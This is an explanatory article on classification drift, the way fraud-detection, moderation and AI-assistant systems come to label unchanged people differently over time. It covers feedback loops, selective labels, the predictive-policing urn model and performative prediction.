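# Gradual drift in how deployed systems categorize people

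## How systems sort people, and what counts as drift

Banks, welfare agencies, online platforms and AI assistants use software to sort the people they deal with into categories, such as customer or fraud risk, ordinary user or rule-breaker, adult or minor. Classification drift is a change over time in how such a system categorizes people who are alike in the respects that matter.

Suppose a bank customer uses her account in the same way for five years. Her salary comes in on the same day each month, she pays the same rent, and she sends the same sum to a brother abroad every quarter. For four years the bank's software approves the transfer. In the fifth year it gives the same transfer a high fraud score, and the bank freezes the account. Since nothing about her has changed, the cause must be a change in the software, the bank's rules, the data the software was trained on, or other customers'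 behavior.

A label like this can be expensive. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports the case of Kyle Horn, the owner of a precious-metals business in San Diego, who says Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it. Eighteen months later, Horn was suing to get the money back. This case alone can't show whether drift had anything to do with the closure, because we would need to know how the bank would have treated the same account a year or two earlier.

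### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these systems compute a numerical score for how likely a person, payment or post is to belong to the category the operator worries about. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. The resulting category is called the label. Machine-learning researchers also use "label" for the recorded truth about a past case, such as "fraud" or "genuine", which a model learns from. Retraining means repeating that learning on newer records. Much of the trouble with drift starts when a system's own output shapes the records it learns from next.

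Two measures of error come up often. The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged people whose flag is correct. The two can differ greatly because they divide by different groups.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 (1%) are fraudsters and 99,000 are honest. The system catches 60% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest customers.

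| | False positive rate of 5% | False positive rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 600 | 600 |
| Honest customers flagged | 4,950 | 14,850 |
| Everyone flagged | 5,550 | 15,450 |
| Precision | 10.8% | 3.9% |

So even at the start, about nine in ten flagged customers are honest. If the false positive rate then rises to 15% while the system catches no more fraud, it flags another 9,900 honest people, and precision drops to 3.9%. A bank that lowered its threshold would normally catch some extra fraud, but even if it flagged all 1,000 fraudsters, precision at a 15% false positive rate would still be only 6.3%.

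The starting numbers are realistic. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, built a set of artificial datasets from a real bank's records of online account applications. Fraud made up 0.85% to 1.5% of applications, depending on the month. They set the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate, a target that clients of fraud-detection firms typically impose because an honest person flagged for fraud may take their business elsewhere.

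Precision is a poor drift alarm on its own because it changes with the share of fraudsters. If the 60% and 5% rates stay fixed and only that share varies across its monthly range, precision moves between 9.3% and 15.5%, even though the system treats every honest customer exactly as before.

### From a flag to a record

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a card-fraud system works, based on one that their industrial partner routinely uses. The payment terminal first checks things like the PIN, the balance and the spending limit. Simple if-then rules that investigators write by hand then refuse requests that look plainly fraudulent. The bank authorises everything else before the finer scoring begins. The software then adds summaries of the cardholder's recent behaviour, such as average weekly spending and the place of the last purchase. More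 hand-written rules and a statistical model score each payment, and the most suspicious ones become alerts.

Investigators phone the cardholder about an alert, record "genuine" or "fraudulent", and block any card that a fraudster has used. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, studied with the payments company Worldline, in which investigators could check only 100 alerts a day and about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent. With fraud that rare, flagging 5% of honest payments would give investigators too many alerts to check, so the system flags only the 100 riskiest cases. The threshold is then the score of the hundredth-riskiest case, so whether a payment triggers an alert depends partly on how suspicious other payments looked that day.

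A payment that nobody checks has no confirmed outcome until the cardholder disputes it or enough time passes (a month, say) for the system to count it as genuine by default. A fraud that the cardholder never notices therefore enters the training data as genuine. The model usually retrains at the end of each day, and its only recent evidence comes from payments that an earlier version flagged as suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that these payments are a biased sample of what customers do. A standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to the more typical cases, did not work in their experiments. They had better results from training one model on the investigated cases and another on the older, fuller records, then averaging the two scores.

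When a fraud alert flags an honest cardholder, an investigator can phone them, discover the mistake and record the transaction as genuine. Newer systems sometimes text the cardholder directly instead, which brings in more of these corrections at some risk to customers' trust, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*. But a bank that rejects an honest applicant never learns of its mistake, because it sees the true outcome only for the people it accepts. This problem is called selective labels, and Jesus and colleagues note that it is known in most areas of financial services. A system can therefore keep making the same mistaken refusal without ever collecting evidence against it.

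Content moderation works similarly, except that the system judges posts, and a person's category depends on the tally of violations. Meta's *Counting strikes* describes the procedure for Facebook and Instagram. The company removes a post that breaks its rules and may then put a strike on the account, depending on the post's severity, context and age. Meta can disable an account after a single post for violations such as child sexual exploitation. Strikes expire after a year. Meta defines precision in *Precision* as the share of posts it acted against that actually broke the rules, and it estimates the number of posts it removed wrongly in *False Positive Volume*. It keeps both figures because the number of mistakes can grow while precision stays level if the company removes more posts.

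AI assistants sort people too. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as conversation topics, the times of day the person uses it and the age of the account. The estimate can change, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, so an account may move from the adult version to the one for teenagers. An adult can reverse this by verifying their age with an outside company, and ChatGPT then stops predicting it.

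A judgement about some requests can also affect how a system treats the whole account. For some of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs extra safety checks when an account has recently sent many requests about cybersecurity or biology that its automated systems rate as potentially risky. The checks may then cover every request from that account, even those on unrelated subjects. They are temporary, but new activity of the same sort extends them, which is a problem for people who work legitimately in computer security. In the service for software developers, OpenAI can suspend a whole organisation's access over one user's flagged requests if the organisation has not given each user a separate identifier, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. All of these systems operate around the language model, which may also form its own internal picture of the person it is talking to, known as a user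 model.

### Five reasons why a label changes

A person's label can change because the person or the population changed, because the operator changed the threshold, a rule, or the model, or because the system's own decisions altered its data.

If the customer with the brother abroad starts laundering money, the bank should flag her, and the new flag is not drift. For a fraud flag, people are "alike in the respects that matter" if they match in whether they commit fraud. An honest customer who moves to another country and trips an alarm has changed, but not in a respect that should count. One such alarm is an ordinary false positive. Classification drift occurs when honest people in general are flagged more often than honest people used to be.

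A system's categorization of people can drift without anyone changing the system, if the population changes. In October 2026, Shrivastav's *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts* relayed an Axios report that large American banks were struggling to tell human customers from AI agents acting in their accounts, and to determine whether the customers had consented. An honest person who lets software pay the bills could come to resemble a thief who has taken over an account. The false positive rate would then rise even though the model and threshold had not changed.

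Operators frequently change thresholds and rules. Fraud investigators, for example, add rules against new schemes and drop rules that produce too many false alarms. If a bank lowers its threshold and a customer who hasn't changed ends up above it, that counts as classification drift. This kind of drift is the easiest to explain, because somebody decided on the change and there should be a record of when.

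A model update is less transparent. Researchers use the term "predictive churn" for the changes in individual predictions when one model replaces another. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) compares the people whose prediction flips in an update with the people on whom equally good models disagree anyway. Individual predictions can change while overall accuracy stays the same. If the bank with 100,000 customers switches to a model that also flags 4,950 honest people, half of whom the old model did not flag, then 2,475 honest customers lose a flag and another 2,475 gain one. Their conduct has not changed, and no figure in the table changes either.

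Finally, the system's decisions can alter the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gave this idea its current form, with lending as the example. A bank rates an applicant as likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. Predictions can also make themselves less accurate, as when fraudsters learn what triggers a flag and stop doing it. And a decision can distort the data without changing anyone's behaviour. A bank that turns away everyone from one district stops learning which of them would have been good customers. Operators usually retrain on such data, which creates a feedback loop.

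Classification drift can come from anything except a relevant change in the person. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in the data performative drift if a deployed model induced it, and intrinsic drift if it came from elsewhere. Both can be present at once, and they are hard to tell apart. An ordinary drift detector reacts to either kind but cannot identify which one it has detected.

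### The standard notation

Statisticians write X for what a system can observe about a person and Y for the truth it is trying to predict, here fraud or no fraud. P(X, Y) is the probability distribution of the two together. Concept drift, the established term in machine learning, means that this joint distribution differs between two points in time:

P<sub>t</sub>(X, Y) ≠ P<sub>t+δ</sub>(X, Y), for some δ > 0.

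The joint distribution is the product of P(X), how common each kind of observed behaviour is, and P(Y|X), how likely fraud is given that behaviour. Researchers therefore ask which part moved:

- A change in P(X) alone is virtual drift, or covariate shift. More customers start paying by phone, and phone payments are no riskier than before.
- A change in P(Y) is prior probability shift, or label shift. The share of fraudsters goes from 1% to 2%.
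- A change in P(Y|X) is real drift. A pattern of transfers that used to be harmless becomes the mark of a new scam.

These can overlap, since P(Y) depends on the other two. The terms are also far from settled, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates competing names for the same changes. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, define real drift as a change in P(Y|X), as most authors do, while *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines it through P(X|Y), the behaviour typical of each class. There is less dispute that an operator typically needs confirmed outcomes to notice a change in P(Y|X), as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) observes. In card fraud, most confirmed outcomes arrive weeks late, and for rejected applicants they never arrive.

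The three changes describe the data, so none of them is itself classification drift, which concerns the label that the system assigns, usually written Ŷ. In this notation, the false positive rate is P(Ŷ = fraud | Y = honest), and precision is P(Y = fraud | Ŷ = fraud). As long as the model and the threshold stay fixed, identical observations get the same label, however much the world changes. For data drift to change the label of a customer whose behaviour stays constant, something else must also happen, such as retraining, a new threshold, or a daily quota of alerts that ranks her against other people.

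The notation shows what changed but not why. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) argues that drifts with quite different causes can look the same in P(X, Y) yet need different remedies. In one of its examples, sicker patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes, the treatment will seem to have become better or worse even though its effect on any given patient hasn't changed. A bank can misread its data in the same way. If it starts sending only its worst cases to investigators, the confirmed fraud rate among investigated customers goes up, even if customers are no more dishonest than before.

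### Gradual drift, sudden faults and old bias

Researchers also classify drift by its shape in time. In abrupt drift, one distribution suddenly replaces another. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while as the new one slowly takes over. In incremental drift, a single distribution changes smoothly. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, for instance with the seasons. Hinder and colleagues note that some researchers reserve the word "drift" for continuous change. Researchers also disagree about whether seasonal changes count. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues treat holiday shopping as concept drift, but *Learning from Data Streams* excludes any change that everyone can foresee.

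*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines drift as gradual if the distribution never moves by more than a chosen amount within a chosen period. The same idea works for error rates. Suppose the bank with 100,000 customers retrains its model every month, and each retraining adds half a percentage point to the false positive rate. The rate would rise from 5% to 15% in 20 months without triggering an alarm set for a rise of a full point in one month. Each month another 495 honest customers would be flagged. In the first month precision would fall from 10.8% to 9.9%, which is well within the range that normal variation in fraud would produce.

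A sudden fault looks very different from gradual drift. Suppose a supplier starts sending amounts in cents where the software expects dollars. Overnight, the software reads thousands of ordinary payments as 100 times larger, many people complain, and engineers can compare the data from the day before with the day after. This is technically abrupt drift, and it does give honest people the wrong label, but engineers can tell when it began and can usually fix it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because some faults develop slowly, such as the errors that build up in an address database nobody maintains.

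Bias present from the start is also distinct from drift, which is a change over time. In the account-opening data of Jesus and colleagues, the best-performing models flagged legitimate applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones, and this gap was present in the first models they trained. A bank that deployed one of those models and never changed it could treat older applicants badly for years without any drift, and a monitor that looks only for change would miss the problem.

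## Mathematical models of systems that learn from their own decisions

A card-fraud model that retrains every night on the payments its last version flagged is part of a feedback loop. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of such loops and worked out their results. These proofs can show that labels drift even if nobody's conduct changes, provided their assumptions hold. They can't establish how often that happens at real banks and platforms, so their relevance to real systems depends largely on how realistic the assumptions are.

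### Five ways a decision can feed back

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and found five kinds of feedback loop, which differ in what the decision alters. Their examples come mainly from lending, policing, college admissions and recommendation, but each kind has a counterpart in fraud detection or content moderation.

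A sampling loop changes who uses a system, and therefore who appears in its data. If a bank keeps freezing the accounts of honest people who send money abroad, some of them will move to another bank. The first bank then has fewer examples of honest customers sending money abroad to learn from, and may become even more suspicious of those who stay. Pagan and colleagues describe the same loop in voice assistants, which work less well for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers stop using the product, so the next version is trained on even fewer of them.

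The decision can also change the person, which is an individual loop. Suppose a platform suspends a teenager over a harmless joke, and he spends the suspension on a forum where abuse is normal. If he comes back and posts abuse, the label "abusive" is now correct. His behavior has changed to fit the label, so this isn't classification drift, but the platform's mistake helped to change him. Checking only whether current flags are accurate would not reveal this problem.

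Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, had studied loops of this sort since 1983, in cases such as multiple personality, child abuse and the poverty line. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) describes how a classification affects the people it covers, and how the changes in those people then alter the classification. His essay *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, calls this the "looping effect". It describes the people as "moving targets" because investigating them changes them until they are "not quite the same kind of people as before". In content moderation, for example, users may learn which words get a post removed and switch to code words. The platform then adds the code words to its list, and people who use them innocently start to lose posts.

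Looping can also stabilize a category, because a label can push people to behave as it predicts. *Capricious Kinds* (2020) discusses this feedback as a problem for Hacking's account. People can respond to a label itself only if they know about it. A bank customer rarely knows her fraud score, so she can react only to what the bank does, such as freezing her account.

In a feature loop, a system's decisions about a person change the inputs it later uses to classify them, even if the person stays the same. Suppose a platform's model uses an account's earlier strikes as an input. One mistaken removal adds a strike, which raises the score of the user's next post, and the platform removes a borderline post that it would have left up a month earlier. This kind of classification drift can happen without retraining the model.

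The model loop works through the training data. With selective labels, the model's current decisions determine which outcomes are available for later training. Retraining alone doesn't create this loop. If the bank somehow learned the outcome of every application, including those it refused, it could retrain daily without creating the loop.

Finally, in an outcome loop, a decision changes the result that the operator later records as the truth. For example, a bank might treat a missed first repayment as a sign of application fraud. If it puts a two-week hold on a suspicious new account, an honest customer's repayment can bounce because of the hold, and the bank records the case as fraud. The loop closes when the bank retrains its model on that record.

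In some of these loops, people act strategically. A fraudster who splits a large transfer to stay under a limit changes only what the bank sees, while one who gives up fraud changes the fraud rate. Pagan and colleagues call both cases adversarial and note that published models often don't clearly distinguish between them. All five loops can run in the same institution at once.

### Some loops correct errors

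Engineers distinguish reinforcing loops, which amplify a disturbance, from balancing loops, which shrink it. Pagan and colleagues think asking where a system settles is more useful, because a reinforcing loop can level off and a balancing one can swing back and forth. They simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform decided whether to recommend a certain video to each user and retrained on the clicks.

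Their feature loop corrected an initial error. The platform began by underestimating one group's interest in the video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 50,000 steps the underestimate had almost disappeared. This happened because each round added accurate, unbiased information about the users' interests. A platform would not get this correction if its strikes came from the same mistaken judgements as before.

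The outcome loop created a new error. Making a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20%, and not making one lowered it by the same amount. After about 10,000 steps, the retrained model overestimated one group's true interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the other's by about the same amount. The model predicted clicks well, but clicks no longer reflected people's interests.

In the sampling simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble the users already there. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89, then stabilized. The researchers chose the starting conditions for these toy simulations, so they can't show which result is typical. Baumann (2025) says in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that feedback loops "occasionally" mitigate bias.

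### Counting crimes only where the police look

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the model loop mathematically, using a district with two areas, A and B, and one police officer. Every morning the officer picks an area at random, with probability proportional to the number of crimes on record there. If the officer finds a crime, the record for that area goes up by one. The aim is to send the officer to each area in proportion to its share of the actual crime.

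An urn of coloured balls behaves the same way. It starts with n<sub>A</sub> red balls for area A and n<sub>B</sub> black balls for area B. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and the officer visits the matching area. The officer finds a crime with probability λ<sub>A</sub> in area A or λ<sub>B</sub> in area B, and if so, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn. The share of red balls is the system's estimate of A's share of crime.

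Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, and that the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Visits that turn up nothing don't change the urn, so they only slow the process. The chance that the next three new balls are red, red and black, in that order, is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders red-black-red and black-red-red have the same chance, so the chance of two reds in any order is 1/4. The chance of three reds is also 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and by symmetry so are the chances of one red and no reds. Every mix is equally likely, however many balls the urn gains. In the long run the red share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

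For other starting counts, the final share x is a random draw from the Beta distribution with parameters n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub>, whose density is proportional to

x<sup>n<sub>A</sub>−1</sup> (1 − x)<sup>n<sub>B</sub>−1</sup>.

The distribution of the final share has an average of n<sub>A</sub>/(n<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub>) and is narrower when the starting counts are larger. With ten balls of each colour, the final share typically lands within about 11 percentage points of one half. With 20 red and 10 black, it centres on two thirds, although the areas are identical. The system's own data never reveal that the areas are identical, but they would if an officer chose which area to visit by tossing a fair coin each morning.

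Now let the crime rate be 10% in A and 11% in B. If the red share is x, the next new ball is red with probability

xλ<sub>A</sub> / (xλ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − x)λ<sub>B</sub>).

At x = 50%, the formula gives 47.6%, which is A's true share of the crime (10/21). But once the red share has fallen to 47.6%, the formula gives 45.2%. The result is lower than x for every x between 0 and 1, so the red share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that, whatever the starting counts, all the attention ends up on B with probability 1.

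That result describes an endless run, and with rates this close, only a very long run comes near it. If we average out the effects of chance, the number of red balls grows as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. The number of black balls must therefore grow about 2,000-fold to halve the ratio of red to black. Starting from ten of each, that takes roughly 290,000 visits, or nearly 800 years at one visit a day. A bank that checked 1,000 accounts a day would halve the ratio in under ten months.

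The drift is faster when the rates differ more or the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on drug-crime figures for two areas of Oakland, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model came to send every patrol to the first area, though sending 56.7% there would have matched the crime rates.

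### Adding reports from outside

Police also hear about crimes from residents, whether or not an officer is nearby. Banks similarly receive reports from cardholders who dispute payments. Ensign and colleagues give residents' reports a weight w<sub>r</sub> and officers' own discoveries a weight w<sub>d</sub>, where the two weights add up to 1. They assume that both the reports and the discoveries track the true crime rates.

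On an average day A's record then grows by w<sub>r</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>d</sub>λ<sub>A</sub>x, because the reports always come in but the discoveries need a visit. B's record grows by w<sub>r</sub>λ<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>d</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>(1 − x). The share x stops moving when A's part of the new records equals x. Solving for that point gives

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ ).

Here λ* is A's true share, 47.6%, and κ compares the weight of the outside reports with the weighted gap in discoveries: κ = w<sub>r</sub>(λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>) / (w<sub>d</sub>(λ<sub>B</sub> − λ<sub>A</sub>)). If reports carry half the weight, κ is 0.105/0.005 = 21, and x = 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%. The same calculation for other weights gives:

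| Weight of outside reports | A's long-run share of attention |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (the true share) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

So a modest flow of independent evidence stops the runaway, though some error remains. The error is larger when the areas' crime rates differ. With rates of 10% and 30% and half the weight on reports, A's share settles at 17.7% when it should be 25%. These results assume that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues call one of their most crucial assumptions. They cite considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

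The correction is to discard some of the discoveries. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. In the urn, this amounts to drawing another ball after each discovery and adding the new one only if the two draws differ in colour. The chance of adding a red ball becomes xλ<sub>A</sub>(1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one becomes (1 − x)λ<sub>B</sub>x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so red and black balls are added in the ratio of the true crime rates. When there are also outside reports, the police filter only the discoveries and give full weight to reports from the area they did not visit.

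Ensign and colleagues also tried this on PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police and others were using at the time. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the program's predictions varied widely from run to run. With the filter on its inputs, they hovered around the correct ratio, though they were still quite noisy. The filter works only if patrols have a known, nonzero chance of visiting each area. It can't correct for an area they never visit, because there are no discoveries there to keep or discard.

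### From areas to groups of people

The urn can represent two groups of bank customers if investigators have a fixed number of checks a day and the bank divides them between the groups in proportion to past confirmed frauds. But a bank normally also records how many people it checked in each group, so it can divide frauds by checks to get fraud rates of 10% and 11%. A model trained on both "genuine" and "fraudulent" outcomes does roughly that division. The runaway comes from counting crimes while ignoring the number of visits, so it doesn't carry over to such a model as long as the bank keeps checking some people in each group.

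The problem is worse if the operator counts accusations instead of confirmed offences. Suppose a platform reviews accounts in proportion to past bans and treats every unappealed ban as proof of abuse. Then λ is the chance that a ban goes unappealed, which may have little to do with abuse. If one group's members appeal slightly less often, perhaps because they don't know how, the urn model predicts that the platform will eventually review only that group's accounts.

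Suspicion can also reduce the data a system collects. Sending officers to an area produces more records about it, but a bank that refuses someone an account never starts a record of their conduct. People, unlike areas, can also leave or react, which brings in the sampling and individual loops. Even if the corrected urn estimates every rate correctly, an honest person in the group with more fraud may still face more checks than an honest person in the other group.

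### When retraining settles down

The urn tracks a single share, but *Performative Prediction* covers a much wider class of models, in which the people or the data may react to a prediction in almost any way. The model's settings, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) denotes the data that appear after the operator deploys those settings. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. Retraining means choosing the settings θ<sub>t+1</sub> that have the lowest average loss on D(θ<sub>t</sub>), the data produced under the previous model.

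A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss, with each model evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce. A simple example shows the difference. A lender has riskier applicants, coded X = 1, and safer ones, coded X = −1. The model predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, and the lender sets interest rates accordingly. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ represents the pre-existing difference between the two types and ε the strength of the reaction to the prediction. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2, and the lender starts with θ = 0, so everyone gets the same rate.

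| Model | θ | Predicted default, riskier type | Actual default under that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| After one training | 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| After two | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| After three | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable model | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| Optimal model | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% |

Each retraining moves the best settings for the next one, but by less each time. In general, this happens if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model's settings. β limits how much a record's pull on the settings can change when the record or the model changes slightly. γ measures how steeply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, so a large γ holds them in place. A unit change in the settings can therefore move the data by up to ε, which changes the pull on the settings by up to εβ and moves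 the best settings by up to εβ/γ. If that is less than one unit, the changes shrink toward zero, and retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. In the lending example, β and γ are both 2 and the ratio is 0.2, so each round leaves a fifth of the remaining distance to the stable model.

Above 1, retraining is not guaranteed to settle. For example, a scam might disappear whenever the bank's model rates it as common, because the bank then blocks it, and return whenever the model rates it as rare. Retraining would then alternate between the two ratings forever. Honest customers whose payments resemble the scam would be flagged in one period and cleared in the next.

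The condition guarantees convergence, but a system that fails it may still settle. *Performative Prediction* tested retraining on credit records of 18,357 people, who in the simulation could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. A procedure that moves the model one small step at a time also converged under weak reactions, although none of the settings met the theoretical condition for that procedure. The simulation used chosen values for the strength of the reaction, but a real lender would have to estimate it, and usually doesn't know how people will respond to a model it hasn't deployed yet.

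A stable or optimal model can still be bad for the people it sorts. At the stable point, the lender's predictions are perfectly calibrated. It predicts that 75% of the riskier type will default, and 75% do, up from 70% before the feedback began. The average squared error falls from 0.21, for the best model without feedback, to 0.188, because more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. The optimal model lowers the error to 0.183 by exaggerating the risk, which pushes still more of the riskier applicants into default. *Performative Prediction* also proves that stable and optimal models are close in their settings and loss when reactions are weak and the loss is well behaved, but the theorem doesn't address fairness.

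The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times, whatever happened in between. That seems doubtful if some people still have old strikes on their accounts, or if some customers left after a false alarm and never returned.

### When the bank sees only the people it accepts

A cut-off causes a more basic problem because the lender never sees whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. If the lender in the example refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 72%, it accepts the riskier applicants after the first training and refuses them after the second. From then on, it can't train on all of D(θ), as the convergence theorem assumes it does.

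Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use a counterexample to show how badly this can fail. Every applicant in it would repay. The single observed feature, x, is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The model gives each person the score θx, where θ can be anything from 0 to some maximum B, and the bank accepts applicants who score 0 or more. The model converts the score into a predicted chance of repayment with the usual S-shaped logistic curve, so a score of 0 means 50%.

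If the bank could see everyone's outcome, retraining would give θ = 0, because any higher value would raise the predictions for the 10% but lower them for the 90%, all of whom repay. At θ = 0 everyone has a score of 0 and the bank accepts them all. But if the bank starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only the people with x = +1. They all repay, so the highest possible θ fits their data best. One retraining moves θ to B, the furthest possible value from the right answer, and further retraining leaves it there.

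With B = 5, the bank would then predict a 99.3% chance of repayment for the people it accepts and 0.7% for the people it refuses, even though all of those it refuses would repay. The model is almost perfect on the data the bank has. Nobody in this example changes their behavior in response to the model, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes of the people refused. The starting point matters, as it does in the urn, because a bank that began at θ = 0 would accept everyone, observe every outcome and stay at 0.

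The example proves only that retraining on accepted people can go as far wrong as possible. It uses a very rigid model, which can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. Even at the correct value, θ = 0, the model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for people who always repay. A model that could also raise everyone's score by the same amount might have avoided the failure. Simulations on bank data could test whether realistic models fail in the same way.

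Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the applications of people the bank refuses. For accepted applicants, the bank trains on the real outcomes. For each refused applicant, it sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment and trains against whichever limit makes the model look worse. Their formula replaces this choice with a smooth approximation, which is slightly more pessimistic. Limits of 0 and 1 are always valid but uninformative. To tighten them, the method assumes that similar people have similar chances of repaying, so that moving one unit in the features changes the chance by at most a constant, L<sub>x</sub>. If L<sub>x</sub> is 0.15 and the nearest accepted applicants, one unit away, repay 80% of the time, the refused person's chance must lie between 65% and 95%.

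With the uninformative limits of 0 and 1, the method moves the model in the two-point example to a θ of about 0.1 instead of B. That is close to the right answer, but the 90% still score just below 0, so the bank keeps refusing them. A small error in θ can thus leave most people with the wrong label. If the bank knew that at least half of the 90% would repay, the method would give a θ of exactly 0 and the bank would accept everyone.

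Let κ now stand for the largest gap, in any one round, between the update Valdrighi and colleagues use and the update the bank would make if it saw every outcome. They prove that if εβ/γ is below 1, the model's settings eventually stay within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the stable model's, or very slightly beyond that. This distance is 1.25κ when the ratio is 0.2 and 10κ when it is 0.9. The gap κ shrinks when the bank refuses fewer people and when the limits are tighter. They don't prove that the method settles on any one model.

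The researchers tested the method in a lending simulation based on American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Decisions changed people's credit scores, and the simulated lender saw repayment only for the applicants it accepted. The method came closer than the alternatives to the stable model that a lender with complete information would reach, and its loss was about the same as that lender's. Training on accepted applicants alone ended further from that model, and adding accepted applicants from the previous two rounds barely helped. The researchers added a separate penalty to limit the difference in average scores between Black and white applicants, since retraining to a stable point wouldn't limit it by itself.

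The method's weak point is its reliance on L<sub>x</sub>, which the main experiments assume the lender knows. A lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn it from accepted applicants, because two populations can look identical above the cut-off and differ completely below it. Using a value 50% too high moved the final model somewhat further from the stable one, at a distance of 0.282 instead of 0.212. A value 50% too low brought it closer, at 0.159, but the limits may then fail to contain the truth for some people, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

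The lender could instead rely on expert judgement, or accept some applicants at random and observe the outcomes. In the simulation, 2,000 random acceptances produced an estimate of 0.287 when the true value was 0.15. The distance to the stable model grew to 0.363, although the average loss rose by only 0.001. Random acceptance would cost a bank worried about fraud more than it cost the simulated lender, because some of the people accepted would be fraudsters the bank would otherwise have stopped.

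## Simulations of retraining on bank data

A bank that blocks an application or a payment usually never learns whether it was fraudulent. When the bank next retrains its fraud model, it can leave the case out of the training data or record it as fraud. Either choice can increase the number of honest people the bank blocks. Researchers tested the effect of recording blocked cases as fraud, using real applications to a bank, and the share of honest applicants flagged roughly tripled within four rounds of training.

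### Leaving blocked cases out

*Beware of False Positive Accumulation* (2018) is a short account by a data scientist who built a model to prevent disputed card payments at IMVU, an online social platform. Once the model was running, the company could see which frauds it had missed, because cardholders disputed them, but not which blocked payments had been good. The next model would target the missed frauds and block more good customers, in addition to those the first model and the analysts' hand-written rules already blocked. Disputes would fall, so the system would seem to be improving. The essay gives no figures for these mistakes because the company couldn't count them. Its remedy is to let a small random sample of payments through unchecked.

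Mistakes could add up quickly if a bank kept its old models running and added a new one each month. Suppose each model wrongly blocks 5% of the honest people who reach it. Two models then block 9.75% of honest people, three block 14.3% and four block 18.5%. In general, n models block a share of 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>, even though each one meets a 5% target.

When a bank replaces its model, the new one has no recent examples of the people the old one rejected. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that retrained on its accepted applicants for 500 rounds, while the population of applicants stayed the same. For one characteristic, the lender had no accepted applicants in the range where applicants were most common. The researchers also had real records from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random.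 Of those borrowers, 66% fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way. A lender that tests its model only on accepted borrowers therefore tests it on a much safer group than its applicants.

### Recording blocked cases as fraud

Labelling every refused applicant a bad risk is a simple and popular technique in credit scoring, according to Kozodoi and colleagues. At Monedo this might have been fairly accurate, since two thirds of the randomly approved borrowers were bad risks and the refused applicants were probably riskier than average. But fraud is much rarer than late repayment, so labelling every refusal as fraud produces much less accurate records.

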